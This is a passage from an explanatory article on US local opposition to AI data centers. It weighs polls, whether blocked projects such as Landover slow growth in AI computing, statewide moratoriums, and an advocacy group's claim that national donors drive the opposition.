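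Winning 40 of 41 votes also overstates how one-sided national opinion is, because these questions mostly reach the ballot where people are already worried. Polls are a better measure of national opinion. Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear or gas plant. In a national poll released the day after the election, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. That result is harder to interpret because it combines two issues, and someone worried about losing a job to AI may not care where data centers are built.

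### Do stalled projects slow AI?

The companies that sell AI computing have kept growing quickly during the backlash. In the first quarter of 2026, when Data Center Watch counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, Google Cloud's revenue grew 63 percent and Amazon's cloud business had its fastest growth in 15 quarters, Fortune reported. Revenue is only a rough guide to computing capacity, though, because it also depends on prices.

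Any effect would also be slow to show up in revenue. Companies install this year's chips in buildings that officials approved years ago, and most of the projects that opponents blocked in 2025 and 2026 would have opened later. Lerner, for example, planned to start construction at Landover in 2026 or 2027, so stopping the project could not have affected any AI model trained so far.

The blocked projects are worth a significant amount of money, but less than headlines imply. In May 2026 the credit-rating firm Moody's expected six large American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, to spend $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Fortune put blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of one year's spending. The top of that range matches Data Center Watch's full $156 billion for 2025, so for that figure Fortune seems to have counted every stalled project as lost and several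 years of construction spending as one year's. Landover's $5 billion is about 0.6 percent of the six companies' expected 2026 spending.

Whether local campaigns slow AI depends more on what limits the builders than on the dollar value of the projects affected. Moody's considered a shortage of semiconductors, especially memory chips, a more pressing constraint than local opposition. If a company can get only so many chips, losing one site mostly changes where it puts them. Fortune similarly described a blocked permit as "a routing problem, not a stop sign" from the companies' point of view.

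That argument is weaker if power or finished buildings become scarcer than chips. OpenAI and Anthropic already can't get enough computing capacity to meet demand, so a six-month delay at a site with a grid connection would hurt them even if another site eventually replaced it. The three largest cloud companies have committed $379 billion to leases that have not yet begun, and many depend on particular buildings opening on time.

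Whether blocked projects move elsewhere is much less certain. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums can push projects to places with more predictable rules. He is probably right, but he has an interest in warning local governments about this. Developers can have substitutes ready, as Related Digital did with its four candidate sites. Amazon has not said whether or where it will build the capacity it planned for Calvert.

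Data Center Watch's totals show where opposition stopped or delayed a project, but not whether the same customer leased a similar building 50 miles away. Nobody can therefore use them to work out how much computing capacity the country lost. A good study of that loss would follow the companies behind a few dozen cancelled projects and compare what they built afterward with what they had planned.

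So far, local campaigns have probably raised developers' costs and lengthened their searches for sites, with little effect on the total amount of AI computing. Statewide limits could change that, because a developer can't avoid them by moving to the next county, though it could still build in another state or abroad. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers in July 2026, and at least 15 states have considered one. In Maryland, a bill for a statewide pause stalled in committee in February, but Mike Tidwell, who directs the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, expects several such bills in January 2027.

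### Are national donors behind the opposition?

Power the Future, an advocacy group that supports fossil fuels and President Trump's data center plans, argues in *Manufactured Outrage* (2026) that local opposition is not really local. The report describes a network of environmental organizations and billionaire donors that supplies the money, lawyers and talking points. It accepts that the residents are real and that their concerns about water and power bills are legitimate.

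Some of its evidence is good. Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, organized a letter from more than 230 groups demanding a national moratorium, and one of its organizers called New York's moratorium bill "our idea". Other groups publish toolkits for local campaigns and share information across states through working groups. Residents who use these toolkits are getting professional help, and voters may reasonably want to know who paid for it.

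The evidence about money is weaker. The report traces $9.5 million from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's foundation to a large progressive fund, but the foundation gave that money in 2019, years before the current fights. The report also lists $3.84 million from a related fund to the Sierra Club, which works on many issues. It doesn't describe either grant as money for opposing data centers.

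Similar language doesn't prove that people are reading from a script, either. Power the Future says materials from Virginia, Wisconsin and Georgia are too alike to be a coincidence. But on water, the Virginia letter refers to "millions of gallons" from one reservoir, the Wisconsin toolkit to "vast volumes of water", and the Georgia material to a withdrawal of 6 million gallons a day. People worried about water use would probably mention how much water a data center uses.

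The theory doesn't fit Landover well. Frazier McCollum started her petition in June 2025, and the county adopted its first pauses that September. Five weeks later, on October 23, Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium and described itself as the first national organization to do so. Power the Future names a Food & Water Watch organizer in Maryland, but that shows only that the group works in the state. The NAACP published its report on the county's data center plans in March 2026, six months after the permit hold began.

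Opponents of the Landover data center got outside help early on from the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), which promoted the petition and helped organize the rallies. But the PSL runs candidates against Democrats, and Frazier McCollum joined a Green Party ticket. Both facts fit poorly with Power the Future's claim that the real agenda is "electing Democrats".

The grants that Hartwell and others found for Frazier McCollum are the closest match to the claim. News reports do not identify the donors or the amounts, so a national foundation could have been one of the donors. But the grants paid for her to take her message elsewhere, which would have helped spread the campaign beyond Landover rather than create it.

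Evidence from Frederick County partly supports both sides of the argument. The Chesapeake Climate Action Network and a local Sierra Club group backed the petition there, but so did the county Farm Bureau and the League of Women Voters. In the primary, the outside money that WTOP traced went to support candidates who favored the larger data center zone. A political committee called Momentum Maryland got all of its $190,000 from a similarly named corporation with a Washington post office box, and spent more than $43,000 on mailers for three candidates, two of whom lost.
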